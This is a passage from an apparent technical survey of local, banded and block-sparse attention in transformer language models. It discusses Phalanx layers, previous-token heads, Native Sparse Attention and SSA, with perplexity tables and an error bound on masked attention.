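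xᵢ = aᵢxᵢ₋₁ + uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the new input and aᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model calculates from the current token, so older inputs fade with every step. The layer also cuts the calculation off after a short distance to suit the hardware. It processes tokens in blocks of 16 and passes information from each block only to the next one, so each token can draw on at most the previous 16 to 31 tokens, depending on its place in the block.

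Models that alternated Phalanx layers with full attention had about the same perplexity as ordinary transformers and trained 18% faster. With three Phalanx layers for every full layer, training was 60% faster and perplexity was still similar. Many layers of a language model can therefore be extremely local, as long as others are not. But perplexity can stay similar even when a model gets worse at long-range retrieval, so this result doesn't show that these models use distant facts as well as ordinary transformers do.

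### What a one-step-back head adds

The narrowest useful window contains only the previous token. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, prove that adding heads with this window to a model with global attention increases the range of patterns it can recognise. Their proof applies to transformers that have no positional encodings and store numbers with fixed precision.

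Suppose a model has to decide whether a string contains an "a" immediately followed by a "b". Global heads can check whether an "a" occurs somewhere before a "b", but not whether it comes directly before it. Heads that attend one step back can compare neighbours, but they move information only one position per layer, so the final output of a model with only these heads depends on just the last few tokens. A model with both kinds can detect the pair where it occurs and carry that information to the end of the string.

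Li and Cotterell make this precise with linear temporal logic, a formal system for statements about order. Global attention corresponds to the operator "at some earlier position", and one-step-back attention to the operator "at the previous position". Each operator can express things that the other can't, so a model with both kinds of attention recognises strictly more patterns than a model with only one. Even with both, a model can't check whether brackets nested two deep are balanced.

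Wider windows are less powerful in this setting. A head that attends to the last two tokens without any position information receives the same blend from "ab" as from "ba", so the blend doesn't show which letter came last, whereas a window of one contains only that letter.

How much this matters in practice depends on the model's depth and position information. Replacing one head that has a window of k tokens with one-step-back heads can take up to k layers, so a shallow model may do better with the wider window. If position information already lets a head identify the previous token, as it does for one head in the first layer of Gemma-7B, the head doesn't need a mask to do so, and the advantage of the narrow window can disappear.

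Li and Cotterell tested the theory by training small models on strings of up to 40 symbols and evaluating them on strings of up to 500. Without positional encodings, the models with global and one-step-back heads were perfect on all six patterns that they can recognise according to the theory, and on neither of the two that they can't. Models with only global heads did not match these results, even with RoPE or sine and cosine positions. Position information can therefore let a model express a rule without ensuring that it learns a version that works on longer strings.

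They also trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. In the mixed models, half of the heads were local, with windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens. A window of one token always gave the lowest perplexity, which was 69.7, 15.2 or 11.5 points lower than with only global heads, depending on the type of positional encoding.

These gaps are too large to expect in a well-trained model. Perplexity can fall by 69.7 only if it started above 70, so the global model was predicting the text poorly. With so little training text, a built-in previous-token head may help mainly because the model doesn't have to learn one. With more training, the model might learn the same head and the advantage might shrink. Li and Cotterell describe the experiment as a sanity check and warn that larger models or datasets could give different results.

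No token in these models could attend to itself, so the main diagonal was empty in every version. The experiment also doesn't compare early layers with late ones, so it supports including some strictly local heads but doesn't show which layers should have them.

### Learning which blocks to keep

A banded mask keeps the same distances whatever the text contains. Block-sparse attention can instead choose the most relevant parts of the text for each token, and a model can learn to work with these choices during training. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, combine three kinds of attention:

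- Compression turns each block of tokens into a single key and value, which gives every token a coarse view of the whole text.
- Selection uses the scores from the compression step to find the most important blocks and attends to their individual tokens.
- A sliding window covers the most recent tokens.

For each token, the model calculates a weight between 0 and 1 for each of the three outputs, then adds up the weighted outputs. Yuan and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model this way on 260 billion tokens. On average, it did better than a model with full attention on general tests, long texts and reasoning.

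The selection step could choose the most recent blocks by itself, but Yuan and colleagues give local attention its own branch because models learn local patterns faster than distant ones. They argue that without a separate window, local patterns could dominate training and leave the other two branches with little chance to learn. Cabannes and colleagues found the same kind of shortcut with wide windows, but they address it by making the window narrower.

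In *SSA*, Shen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method depends on its window. They trained 1-billion-parameter versions in which the selection step chose 256 tokens, with and without a 128-token window. The table shows perplexity on books at different lengths, first for models trained on texts of 8,000 tokens and then after further training on texts of 32,000.

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
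|---|---|---|---|---|
| With window | 15.66 | 15.33 | 15.20 | 15.00 |
| Without window | 16.29 | 16.01 | 15.99 | 18.16 |
| With window, further training | 15.93 | 15.60 | 15.46 | 15.21 |
| Without window, further training | 16.18 | 15.87 | 15.73 | 15.51 |

The window lowered perplexity at every length, most of all at 32,000 tokens before the further training. After that training, it lowered perplexity by only 0.25 to 0.30. Shen and colleagues conclude that the method owes its good perplexity largely to the window and not to its choice of blocks. But removing the window also reduced the number of tokens each position could attend to. A version that replaced the window with 128 additional selected tokens would show whether the model needs recent tokens in particular or simply more tokens.

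Shen and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage that a mask can do to the output of one attention head:

‖full output − masked output‖ ≤ δ × (length of the longest hidden value vector + length of the masked output)

Here δ is the share of the full attention weight that the mask removes. After masking, the softmax scales up the remaining weights so that they sum to 1. The full output equals (1 − δ) times the masked output, plus the contribution of the hidden tokens. The difference between the two outputs is therefore that contribution minus δ times the masked output. Each of these two parts is at most δ times as long as the longest value vector, so the outputs differ by at most 2δ times that vector's length.

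The same limit applies to a banded mask in an early layer. If the band holds 95% of the attention and no value vector is longer than 1, the head's output can change by at most 0.1. But if 4,000 tokens outside the band each receive a weight of 0.0001, the mask removes 40% of the attention, and the limit rises to 0.8. The limit covers only one head at a time, so in a model with masks in many layers, it doesn't account for how the masks in earlier layers change the vectors each layer receives.

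To keep δ small, Shen and colleagues randomly choose full or block-sparse attention at each training step and add a penalty for differences between the two outputs in every layer. They compared this method, SSA, with MoBA, which trains only on selected blocks, and with a model trained only with full attention. All three models had 1 billion parameters. The "sparse" columns show results when each token can attend to 256 selected tokens.

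| Training | Perplexity, full | Perplexity, sparse | Short tests, sparse | Facts found in 8,000 tokens, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 15.13 | 17.05 | 59.6% | 9.2% |
| Selected blocks (MoBA) | 16.68 | 16.54 | 58.7% | 28.2% |
| Both (SSA) | 15.28 | 15.96 | 60.3% | 33.6% |

As expected, training with the mask reduced the degradation in perplexity. But on the short tests, the model trained only on selected blocks did worse than the model masked after training. Shen and colleagues suggest that a model learns less when it never attends to most of the text, because the hidden tokens contribute nothing to that training step. Training with both kinds of attention avoided most of this problem.

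Retrieval remained much worse than with full attention, where both SSA and the fully trained model found every fact at this length. Even when a model has been trained with a mask and selects its own blocks, 256 tokens are often too few to include the token it needs.
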